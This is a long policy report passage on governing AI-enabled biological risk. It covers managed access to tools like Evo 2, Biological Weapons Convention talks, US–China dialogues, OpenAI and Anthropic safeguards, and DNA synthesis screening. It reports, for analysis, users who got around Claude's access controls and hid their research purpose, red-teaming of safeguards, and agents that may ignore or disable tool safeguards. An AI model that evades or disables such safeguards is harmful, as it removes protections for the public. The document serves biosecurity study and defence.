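Carter and Butchello's framework could greatly change access to Evo 2, which anyone can now download. The model resembles the framework's level 2 example. If it belongs at that level, its developers could still let anyone use a hosted version, but they would have to check the identity and affiliation of people who wanted the full model. They might reply that leaving out data on some viruses had already made such checks unnecessary. The framework lets developers set their own risk levels, so their view would probably prevail. Developers know their tools best, but they also have a reason to choose a low level.

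Several interviewees worried about fairness, because a check on affiliation favours people at rich, well-known universities and may exclude a capable scientist at a new institution in a poor country. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge the answers. A hosted tool can help such scientists because they don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model.

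Checks at the higher levels also take staff and money, which many university laboratories lack. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to support shared platforms that would check users for many tools at once.

Competition may be a harder obstacle to managed access. Google DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Six months after its release, another team released an openly available competitor, Boltz-1. Teran describes Boltz-1 as comparable in ability, although its developers used a quarter of the computing power for training. If rivals can copy a dangerous tool that quickly, managed access will mainly provide time to build other defences.

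Jaime Yassif, who leads NTI's work on biology, wrote soon after publication that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners to build a demonstration platform. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, plans managed access for its own platform of pandemic data and AI tools, also with risk-based tiers. CEPI credits earlier work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and wants to base its practices on the commitments that protein designers made in 2024. NTI may also have influenced the plan, since a CEPI employee belongs to its forum, but the evidence for its influence is weaker than for theirs.

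### The Biological Weapons Convention

Some diplomats were using NTI's work before the forum had published anything. The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership of governments and other organisations that works on infectious disease. Its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which covers AI, cites NTI's 2023 report in the notes. The statement does not bind any government.

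The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members, who created a working group in 2022 to strengthen it. The website CBW Events publishes regular reports from the group's sessions. According to its report *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group has to examine measures on seven topics. One is how to respond to developments in science and technology, and another is compliance and verification.

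NTI held a lunchtime event in Geneva during the group's August 2025 session. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists Teran, Ayodotun Bobadoye and Brian Tse as speakers, who had all signed the July statement. Such events run alongside the official talks. Diplomats may attend and ask questions, but the speakers' ideas enter the negotiations only if a government takes them up.

The diplomats were already discussing a permanent scientific advisory body, which could cover AI. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, presented a chart of the body's reporting powers, which he had modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's scientific advisory board. Science had been among the group's topics since 2022, before NTI's event, though the event may have given some delegates another reason to care about it.

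A year later the BWC Working Group was still negotiating. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) reports that during the session of 17–21 August 2026, delegates had trouble turning informal agreement on text into formal agreement. They ended the session by adopting a short procedural report, as they had at earlier sessions. The draft of their main report reached its seventh revision the following week, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had until December to finish it, and CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) noted that much remained to be done.

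Experts kept trying to help from outside the formal talks. On 20 and 21 August 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held two dialogues with the treaty's small support unit (UNIDIR, 2026). Participants discussed how scientific tools could support the treaty and how to design a lasting advisory body. In November, with the deadline close, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* for measures that would cover AI and threats to agriculture and materiel.

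#### Why consensus is slow

The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Without opposing the whole idea, a government that dislikes a plan for a scientific advisory body can ask for another revision, or offer to accept the body only if it cannot publish anything that a member's expert opposes.

In August 2025, delegates discussed what "consensus" would mean in the advisory body's reports. If every expert had to agree, one government's expert could block a warning about a new AI model, but if a majority could publish, some governments might refuse to create the body. A diplomat may reasonably accept a weak advisory body and hope to strengthen it later, but those changes would also need consensus.

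Majority support has not been enough to secure binding rules in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Meyer, who also represented Brazil in those talks, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a treaty and blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

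Consensus is important because a rule against biological weapons does little good if a country able to make them has rejected it, and a government that has agreed to every word has fewer excuses for ignoring it. But reaching consensus can be slow, which is a serious drawback for a subject like AI. A new model may come out every few months, so delegates who spend four years on a text could end up describing models that nobody uses any more.

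#### Using AI to verify the treaty

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no technical details. The aim is attractive because the treaty has never had a verification system, and AI could help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme.

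An inspector's hardest task is determining the purpose of a laboratory's work. Nathan Paxton, writing in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* in September 2026, points out that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Anthropic faced this problem when it examined suspicious use of its own models. Its staff considered the subject of the research and the model's abilities, as well as the user's country, the credibility of the user's institution and whether the user was hiding their identity or location. A verification system would have to make similar judgements about governments, which can hide much more than individuals can.

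Even an accurate AI system for monitoring laboratories would help only if other countries trusted it. They would want to know who had chosen its data, who could change the software, and whether it examined American laboratories as closely as their own. Somebody would still have to visit any site it flagged. Governments would have to settle all of this by consensus, so AI could reduce analysts' workload without making the diplomacy much easier.

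### Biology at the AI summits

Governments have also discussed biological risks at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At that first summit, they named biotechnology as one area where they were especially concerned about the risks from advanced AI. In Seoul in May 2024, they pledged to work on thresholds for severe risks, including the point at which an AI system could meaningfully help someone obtain or use a biological weapon.

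In February 2025, experts were still working out how to define the levels of AI ability that would pose unacceptable biological risks. NTI and RAND made this a goal of their Paris workshop that month, where staff of government AI safety institutes met AI developers and biosecurity experts. NTI reported that participants wanted technical experts to agree on these levels, called red lines, and then to win political support for them. Safety institute staff also wanted a research agenda for safeguards and thought outside experts could help write it.

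In RAND's account, Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe a more gradual approach. Participants recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs tied to "if–then" rules. For example, a developer might promise that if a model helps novices complete a specified harmless laboratory task more often, only users it has vetted may ask about related subjects. The developer could follow this rule without first calculating the total risk of an attack, which nobody knows how to do. Participants also wanted safe substitutes for dangerous experiments, ways to share warnings without exposing private data, and rules that officials could update as the technology changed.

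The two accounts are compatible, since a red line is a strict if–then rule. But each organiser wrote its own account, and NTI listed its own forum among the places where the safety institutes could keep working together. The forum may well be suitable, though NTI is likely to favour it.

Thresholds are of little use if two laboratories test the same model and get different results. NTI and Concordia AI have therefore started another working group in the forum, with technical help from SecureBio. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run biological tests of AI. NTI explains that a difference in scores may come from how testers set up the test rather than from the model. The members plan to agree on common terms and the minimum details that testers should report.

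The planning document from NTI (2026) cautions that a test can measure a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards or the uplift it gives to people, but none of these directly measures biological risk. Governments that set a threshold will therefore still have to decide how much of a measured ability to accept.

### Talks with China

The evaluation group works on methods. Other American and Chinese experts have tried to agree on policy through unofficial dialogue, known as Track II, in which they speak for themselves and can explore compromises their governments have not approved.

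INHR, a nonprofit with offices in Geneva, runs one such dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The dialogue is mainly about military AI and includes retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries, among them Russia and India. In May 2024 the organisers convened a group on AIxBio, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. In 2025 the group's members met other experts in Geneva, at a UN-backed AI summit and the Biological Weapons Convention, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

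That December, INHR published the results as INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The 20 recommendations cover training, safety tests, national policy and international cooperation. Several are quite practical:

- Each country should have an official technical contact for other governments, so that a warning about AI and biology reaches someone who understands it.
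- Testers who look for dangerous abilities in a model should not confirm them in a laboratory if that could create something dangerous. They should use safe substitute experiments.
- Testers should examine models together with the robots and other tools that people connect to them.
- Governments should set DNA screening policies that also cover makers of desktop machines for producing DNA.
- Members of the Biological Weapons Convention should consider a way to get scientific advice on AI.

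INHR often softened the wording. On openly available models, for instance, it asks governments to "consider under what circumstances" regulation might be appropriate, which both supporters and opponents of regulation could accept. The breadth of the endorsements is more impressive, with endorsers from China, Russia, India, Guinea, Poland and the United States, among others, including IBBIS, an international body that works on DNA screening. CNAS helped with the drafting but does not endorse documents as an institution, and INHR warns that participants do not necessarily agree with every point. Another INHR version omits the Russian endorser, St Petersburg State University, and adds two other organisations without explanation.

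NTI has a separate dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). According to NTI, the two organisations brought experts together online. In February 2026 they published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They made seven requests, the firmest of which is for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. They also asked for joint assessments of new risks, investment in safeguards for AI, and shared standards for overseeing dual-use research. Both said that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

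Agreement was probably easier because NTI and CACDA focused on terrorists and other non-state actors, so neither side had to discuss whether the other's government might have a weapons programme. Mandatory screening is still a real commitment to recommend, and it is stronger than anything in the forum's 2025 statement. However, they want it "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which lets each government decide how strict to be.

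Official talks have been less specific. On 24 September 2026, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping, Paxton urged both leaders to start work on AI and biological weapons. After the summit, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether biology is on the agenda. AI is a broad enough topic that officials could easily include biology, and they could start from the proposals of the two unofficial dialogues. But they could also spend years on military AI or computer chips first.

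### The risk of sharing with rivals

Some people think such cooperation is naive or dangerous. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (August 2026), James Lewis dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and bioweapons as "disconnected from reality". Others, including the US senator Ted Cruz and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to keep China from gaining access to American advances in AI.

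A developer that shares its test results with foreign experts also reveals what its model can do. A detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat the same safeguard elsewhere. A government with a secret weapons programme could send scientists to a dialogue to learn what other countries can detect, and the other participants would find it hard to discover the deception.

NTI's Paxton replies that keeping China out has its own risks. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one subject to another. American politicians and executives describe AI as a technology that might end humanity, and then say the United States must control it. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders could take this as a threat and revise their view of US intentions for biological weapons. Each side might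 then take precautions that look aggressive to the other. This is plausible, but it depends on Chinese leaders' private beliefs, which outsiders can rarely establish.

The two sides of this argument often mean different kinds of information. Sharing model weights or the details of a broken safeguard could directly help an attacker. The forum's evaluation group intends to publish definitions, reporting standards and a safe way to design a test, which carry much less risk. Experts interviewed by Teran worried that export controls might also apply to model evaluations, which would make it harder to compare American and Chinese models. Officials could reduce that problem by stating which parts of an evaluation researchers may discuss abroad.

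Screening DNA synthesis orders may be the easiest area for the United States and China to cooperate on. A Chinese supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects Americans too, and both governments could require screening without sharing any information about their AI models.

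## Company summits and the practice of model developers

AI developers can act on a meeting's advice faster than almost anyone else. A company can change how it releases a model in a few weeks without outside approval, whereas diplomats need other governments to agree before they can change a rule. Outsiders often cannot tell why a company made a change unless it publishes its reasons.

OpenAI is a good test case because it hosted a biodefense summit and within a year had introduced several measures of the kind such meetings recommend.

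### OpenAI's summit of July 2025

OpenAI announced the summit on 18 June 2025, in one paragraph of a long post about safeguards. It wanted guests to share progress and explore dual-use risks. It also wanted to build closer ties with governments and find defensive uses for its models.

The fullest public account is two sentences by Teran in NTI's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a guest list, agenda or proceedings.

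Some organisers disclose much more. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) published the agenda and attendee list of its meeting that November on advanced AI models and biological risk. It also said that the takeaways were its own views and not a consensus.

OpenAI disclosed more about a broader forum on AI and science, which it held in San Francisco on 17 June 2026. *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum on Building the Future* (Pruet, 2026) names ten of the speakers and reports the working groups' proposals. For example, the national security group wanted governments and AI companies to look for coming capabilities together, so that new models would not surprise them.

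The guests in 2025 may have had better reasons for privacy, since some were government researchers working on biodefense. But OpenAI could have published an agenda without identifying any of them.

### What OpenAI did next

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), released with it, describes the system's tests and safeguards. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any model.

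"High" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that OpenAI decided in advance would require stronger safeguards. A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called its decision precautionary. It gave the same explanation for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the *GPT-5* system card.

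OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (16 April 2026) describes a model built for drug discovery and other biological research. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply to use it. Applicants had to show that their research was legitimate and would benefit the public, that they had controls against misuse, and that only approved people would have access. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

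On 29 May, OpenAI started a programme that offers vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind so that they can build tools for preventing, detecting or responding to outbreaks (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The company also opened the model to selected US and allied government bodies.

The first partners included the Livermore laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and CEPI. Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test the model in its work screening DNA orders. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists SecureDNA as another partner working on screening.

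Applicants must explain how they will use the model responsibly, control access to it, and share their results, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI does not give rejected applicants detailed feedback, so a laboratory it does not already know may never learn which part of its application fell short.

On 4 June, OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan has five parts:

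- giving trusted defenders access to advanced models
- speeding up the development of medical countermeasures
- building systems that warn of outbreaks earlier
- improving diagnosis, preparedness and response
- measuring how AI affects both the risk and the defences

In a footnote, OpenAI rules out using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Most of its other commitments are general. OpenAI wants people to judge its work by results such as earlier warnings and faster responses, but it sets no budget, deadline or numerical target for any of them.

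### Did the summit make a difference?

OpenAI had planned most of these measures before the summit. Its June 2025 post described training its models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring their use, and hiring specialists to try to defeat the safeguards. The company had already put early versions of these measures in models such as o3, and a committee of its board had reviewed the approach. OpenAI expected future models to reach "High". It was also writing rules to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models, which is the idea behind GPT-Rosalind's access programme.

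OpenAI did not cite the summit later either. When it announced Rosalind Biodefense, it traced the programme to ChatGPT agent, tests by outside groups, and work with government institutes, Los Alamos and the Frontier Model Forum. The action plan does not mention the summit.

The timing does not show whether the summit influenced OpenAI. In the ten months between the summit and Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI could have acted on guests' advice or developed a product it already wanted. OpenAI announced only the month of the summit, so it is unclear whether guests met before or after the release of ChatGPT agent on 17 July. If they met before it, they had at most about two weeks to influence safeguards that OpenAI had already described in June.

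OpenAI published the action plan on the day the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense held its public meeting on AI, which had an OpenAI employee on the programme. The company could not have written the plan in response to that day's discussion, though it may have chosen the date to attract attention.

OpenAI probably would have done most of this without a summit, because it wanted to sell a strong biology model and needed some way to keep dangerous customers out. The summit could still have introduced OpenAI to later partners or shown it what government researchers needed. A guest list that included Livermore and CEPI would strengthen that claim. Los Alamos's presence would be weaker evidence, because it was already working with OpenAI.

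There is better evidence that individual experts influenced the safeguards. OpenAI consulted specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism early on to work out how someone might misuse a model. According to Teran, this work suggested that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. OpenAI therefore decided to look for suspicious patterns over time as well as block individual answers. Nobody has published a comparable example of a change OpenAI made because of the summit.

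### Biological thresholds

Other developers also set limits like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reported that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk.

Anthropic activated stronger protections, named AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's policy already contained the threshold for these protections. Anthropic acted because the model had improved so much on its tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop a weapon.

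In the most relevant tests, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic had also run a pilot in a laboratory and found no evidence of uplift, but only eight people took part and the tasks were fairly basic.

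Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus adopted similar policies on uncertainty, in that neither waited for proof that a model had crossed its threshold. This is reasonable when a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, but it gives each company a lot of discretion. Two companies could see the same scores and disagree about whether they could still rule out the risk.

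Crossing a threshold also changes what a company has to prove. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, argues that OpenAI was, for the first time, relying on safeguards to make a model safe. OpenAI could previously argue that its models lacked the dangerous ability, but it can no longer use that argument if the safeguards fail.

The practice has become routine at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company updated ChatGPT for all users, including those who don't pay. It treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as "High" in biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*.

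Regulators had drawn attention to the same danger early on. Peppin and colleagues (2025) note that President Biden's 2023 executive order named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models. The order also set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act mentions biological risks among the dangers of general-purpose models.

Biden's order may have encouraged the companies to set their thresholds, but they kept the thresholds after the US government rescinded it. The Center for Health Security's meeting took place about 18 months before Anthropic activated its protections. The meeting could have influenced the companies, but neither has credited it.

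### Tests by outsiders

A developer has reasons to underestimate the danger of its own model, so outside testers can be a useful check. OpenAI and Anthropic give models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before release. SecureBio tested the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent and tried to get around its safeguards, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI also pays people who report weaknesses in its biological safeguards.

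Few people have the skills to test AI safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI found that most specialists in breaking AI safeguards could not tell whether an answer about biology was dangerous, and that most biologists who could tell had little experience of getting past safeguards. For the most sophisticated tests, OpenAI forms teams that include both.

Company policies and cooperation with governments seem to have done more than any summit to spread this practice. Anthropic describes its work with the two government institutes as voluntary. A developer could therefore stop cooperating, or release a model despite the testers' concerns. The company also controls much of what the public learns about the results. Voluntary tests are still useful because a tester can find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

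### Blocking dangerous requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both use automated systems to monitor conversations and block some dangerous answers. Anthropic's systems check what users ask and what the model is about to answer, focusing on a narrow range of harmful information. OpenAI sorts biological material into three groups, which Teran compares to traffic lights. It blocks direct requests for help with weapons and answers basic scientific questions. The model usually gives only general answers on subjects in between, which matter to honest researchers but could also help an attacker.

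Human reviewers investigate some of the cases the software flags. They can consider a user's behaviour over time, which helps when each question looks innocent by itself. OpenAI may suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact the police. A scientist with an unusual but legitimate project may look suspicious, so the company needs some way to correct its mistakes.

These practices grew mainly out of company research and policy. They are common among the strongest chatbots, but some work much better than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how often models refuse dangerous questions about biology. Refusal rates ranged from below 10% to nearly 100%. Because a model could score well by refusing every question about viruses, SecureBio also measures how often models refuse harmless questions.

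### Controlling access and data

OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind through managed access, and in September 2026 it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. Google DeepMind earlier limited access to AlphaFold 3.

NTI called for a framework for managed access to biological tools in November 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced its plan for vetted institutions. NTI might have influenced the company, though OpenAI does not credit NTI in its announcements. NTI published its detailed framework in January 2026, too late to have inspired the original plan.

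OpenAI's first access rules favoured large organisations, because applicants needed a business account and secure, well-managed computer systems. The biodefense programme is open to more applicants, including universities, nonprofits and small companies in any country. OpenAI still decides who gets access, so a scientist it wrongly rejects has to find another tool or persuade the company to reconsider.

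Developers of biological models more often try to limit what a model learns. The teams behind Evo 2 and ESM3, for example, left some data on viruses out of training. The case that a scientific meeting influenced developers is stronger here than it is for chatbot safeguards, because the protein designers' commitments came before Evo 2 and one of the scientists behind Evo 2 had signed them. However, the commitments did not specifically require anyone to exclude viral data.

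*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on the kind of data excluded from its original training. The retrained model gained only modest ability at the task they tested, so the exclusion may still have made misuse harder.

### Publishing cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the clearest public example of a developer disclosing suspected biological misuse. It covers accounts that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five biological cases but mostly concerns other kinds of misuse, such as hacking and fraud.

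McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in the biological cases got around Claude's regional access controls and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

Newspapers differed on how much the cases proved. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models to develop weapons. McPhillips wrote more cautiously that the work could have supported weapons development.

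Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that none of the users had openly announced a plan to kill people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company chose to be cautious where the purpose of the research was unclear.

Andrew Weber, who helped lead the group that condemned biological weapons at Asilomar in 2025, reviewed the report before publication. He called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A government's interest in dangerous research can be alarming even when a chatbot gives mainly clerical help, which is what Anthropic estimated happened in the bird flu case.

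The report came from Anthropic's own monitoring, and there is no sign that a conference prompted it. The Washington Examiner described the report as the industry's first known disclosure of its kind. One company's report is not enough to establish a norm, and developers have a reason not to publish, because reporting misuse attracts headlines about weapons, which a rival avoids if it finds nothing or does not look.

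### How rival companies compare notes

AI companies keep many details of their models secret from one another, but someone banned by one company can turn to another. The Frontier Model Forum gives competitors a way to discuss such problems. It consults experts inside and outside its member companies, then publishes papers without attributing views to particular firms.

The Frontier Model Forum published a paper on biological thresholds on 12 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated its stronger protections. On 30 July, almost two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the Forum published a list of possible safeguards against misuse. The list was mainly for chatbots and covered only the most severe dangers, such as the creation and use of a biological weapon. The Forum's members already had several of these safeguards, so the list probably described existing practice more than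 it created new practice. A shared description can still help a company building safeguards for the first time.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which considers what could happen when general-purpose agents operate biological design tools. An agent could help someone without the necessary training by choosing a suitable tool, preparing the data and explaining the results. It could also help an expert combine several tools to produce more dangerous designs. A company that tested the agent and the tools separately might miss both problems.

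The paper draws on experiments by RAND. In June 2026, a RAND team found that agents could already handle the first steps of selecting and operating biological tools. In July, a second team reported on software barriers meant to stop agents from using such tools. The Forum concluded that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It recommended combining protections in the model, the software that runs the agent, and the biological tools. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, records of the agent's actions and human review.

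Companies would also have to change how they monitor use. A reviewer can often judge how a chatbot is being used by reading a conversation, but the purpose of an agent's work may become clear only from a long series of actions in different programs. The Forum wants developers to look for warning signs across the whole series.

The paper's advice is useful, but it does not bind the Forum's members. The Forum writes that developers "may be well-positioned" to test for these risks and "may" consider giving trusted users access first. A reader cannot tell which companies already do either. The Forum could publish a yearly table showing which members follow each recommendation, although some might refuse to take part if the comparison made them look bad.

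### Most biological tools have no safeguards

Safeguards are rarer among the AI tools that biologists use than the practices of the largest AI companies suggest. NTI has cited a figure of under 3% for the share of biological AI tools with any safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 biological models for Epoch and found a matching share. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards than the rest.

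Epoch later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them from after September 2024:

| Group | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| Leading general-purpose models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last figure equals about 17 models. Developers limited the training data for roughly six of those, as Evo 2's developers did. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

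The overall figures include many models that do harmless work, and a tool that predicts how well a drug will bind to a protein may need no safeguard at all. Epoch relied on what developers had written down, and an AI system extracted most of the information from their papers. Staff checked every safeguard the system found but may have missed some that it overlooked. Epoch did not assess how well the safeguards worked. Sentinel Bio paid for both counts.

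In a separate survey described by Chan and colleagues, researchers identified 1,107 biological AI tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, meaning that anyone could obtain and change them. That percentage comes from a small group, apparently 8 of 13 tools. The researchers also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. One would expect a correlation if developers were routinely restricting the riskiest tools.

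Universities make most of the biological models in Epoch's database. A professor may share a model because other scientists need it to check the results, and a rule written for OpenAI could be impossible for a group of five researchers to follow.

Safeguards on a few widely used models could carry over to many others built on them. About one in five models in Epoch's database builds on an earlier model, and 58 of them use the ESM-2 family of protein models. Funders could therefore start by paying the developers of popular base models to assess risks before release. The benefit would be smaller for models that anyone can download, because later developers might remove the safeguards.

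### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models present a similar problem for general-purpose AI. In SecureBio's test, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in ability. Someone blocked by OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore need to wait only a few months for a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

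The delay still gives defenders time, as it does with managed access. Companies with closed models also serve a huge number of people, some of whom would not bother to find and run another model.

Kaelber, a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, doubts that stronger safeguards on leading models will do much to prevent biological attacks (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). He thinks they would help more against cyberattacks. He argues that specialised tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that these tools cannot invent an entirely new one. Because people would still need physical materials to make a virus, he puts more weight on preparing for pandemics of known viruses.

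Preparedness would help whether an attacker used a chatbot, a specialised tool or no AI at all, so a summit made up of chatbot companies would miss much of the problem. The safeguards would still be worthwhile if they prevented even a few attacks.

### When the host sells the tool

OpenAI has a financial interest in how governments use AI for biodefense. It began charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind on 5 October 2026, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* presents an updated version as a tool for the life sciences industry "at enterprise scale". The biodefense programme gives some developers free access to the model, but users who build their work around it may become paying customers.

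The action plan also combines public benefit with commercial interest. OpenAI asks governments to identify the most important threats, pay for places to test new tools, and modernise how they buy technology. Each request could improve public health, but together they would also make it easier for OpenAI to sell to governments. OpenAI does not discuss this conflict of interest in the plan.

OpenAI would have trouble giving neutral advice about whether a health department should spend money on an AI model or on more nurses and laboratory staff. It can provide evidence about what its model does well, but an independent group should compare the costs. The same is true of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives joined OpenAI's in calling for laws against AI-enabled biological weapons.

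Livermore and CEPI may benefit greatly from GPT-Rosalind, and their staff and OpenAI's attend or organise meetings that discuss who should have access to such models. Livermore's director spoke at OpenAI's forum less than three weeks after the company named the laboratory as a partner. Financial interest does not make a company's advice wrong, and OpenAI knows more than outsiders about what the model can do. But organisers could ask participants to disclose free or early access to a company's models, much as medical journals ask authors to disclose support from drug companies.

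## From expert advice to rules on synthetic DNA

The most widely supported recommendation in AIxBio is that companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA should check what customers order and who the customers are. This requires almost nothing of AI developers, and experts had called for such checks long before chatbots existed. In November 2026 the US government backed the checks with serious penalties, but only for people and organisations that take federal research money.

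Customers usually order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a string of letters. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, one that could contribute to disease or poisoning, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, described these steps in The Scientist.

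### Why people who disagree about AI agree on screening

Screening takes place when a design is about to be made into physical DNA, so the same check can stop a dangerous design whether it came from a chatbot, a biological design tool or an old journal article. It also remains useful if AI turns out to add less risk than people fear.

Synthetic DNA suppliers are easier to regulate than people who download open-weight AI models. Fairly few companies make long pieces of DNA to order, and officials can find, test and fine them, whereas nobody has a list of the people who hold copies of an open-weight model.

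A screening rule also doesn't restrict AI models, so people who oppose any limit on AI can support it, as can people who want to stop AI development altogether. AI companies can support it without delaying a product, which makes their support easier to get but less impressive.

### Two decades of earlier proposals

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended federal guidelines for screening orders, according to a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute.

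Some experts opposed binding rules. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take too long to write and are hard to update as technology changes. It favoured voluntary guidelines that the government would encourage. Later events partly support this argument, because US officials have missed their own deadlines by more than a year. But suppliers were free to ignore voluntary guidelines.

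In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen. That November the US health department, HHS, published its own draft voluntary guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (Federal Register, 2009). HHS gave the public 60 days to comment and received 22 responses. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (HHS, 2010), records that the American Association for the Advancement of Science also hosted a meeting about the draft. Expert meetings have therefore been part of screening policy since the first federal guidance, more than a decade before NTI's workshop on AI.

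The idea of using research grants to enforce screening is also old. Years before the AIxBio meetings, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of making genes kept falling, but checking a possible match still took up a highly paid employee's time. She wanted the government to require all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, which would bring customers to the suppliers that screened.

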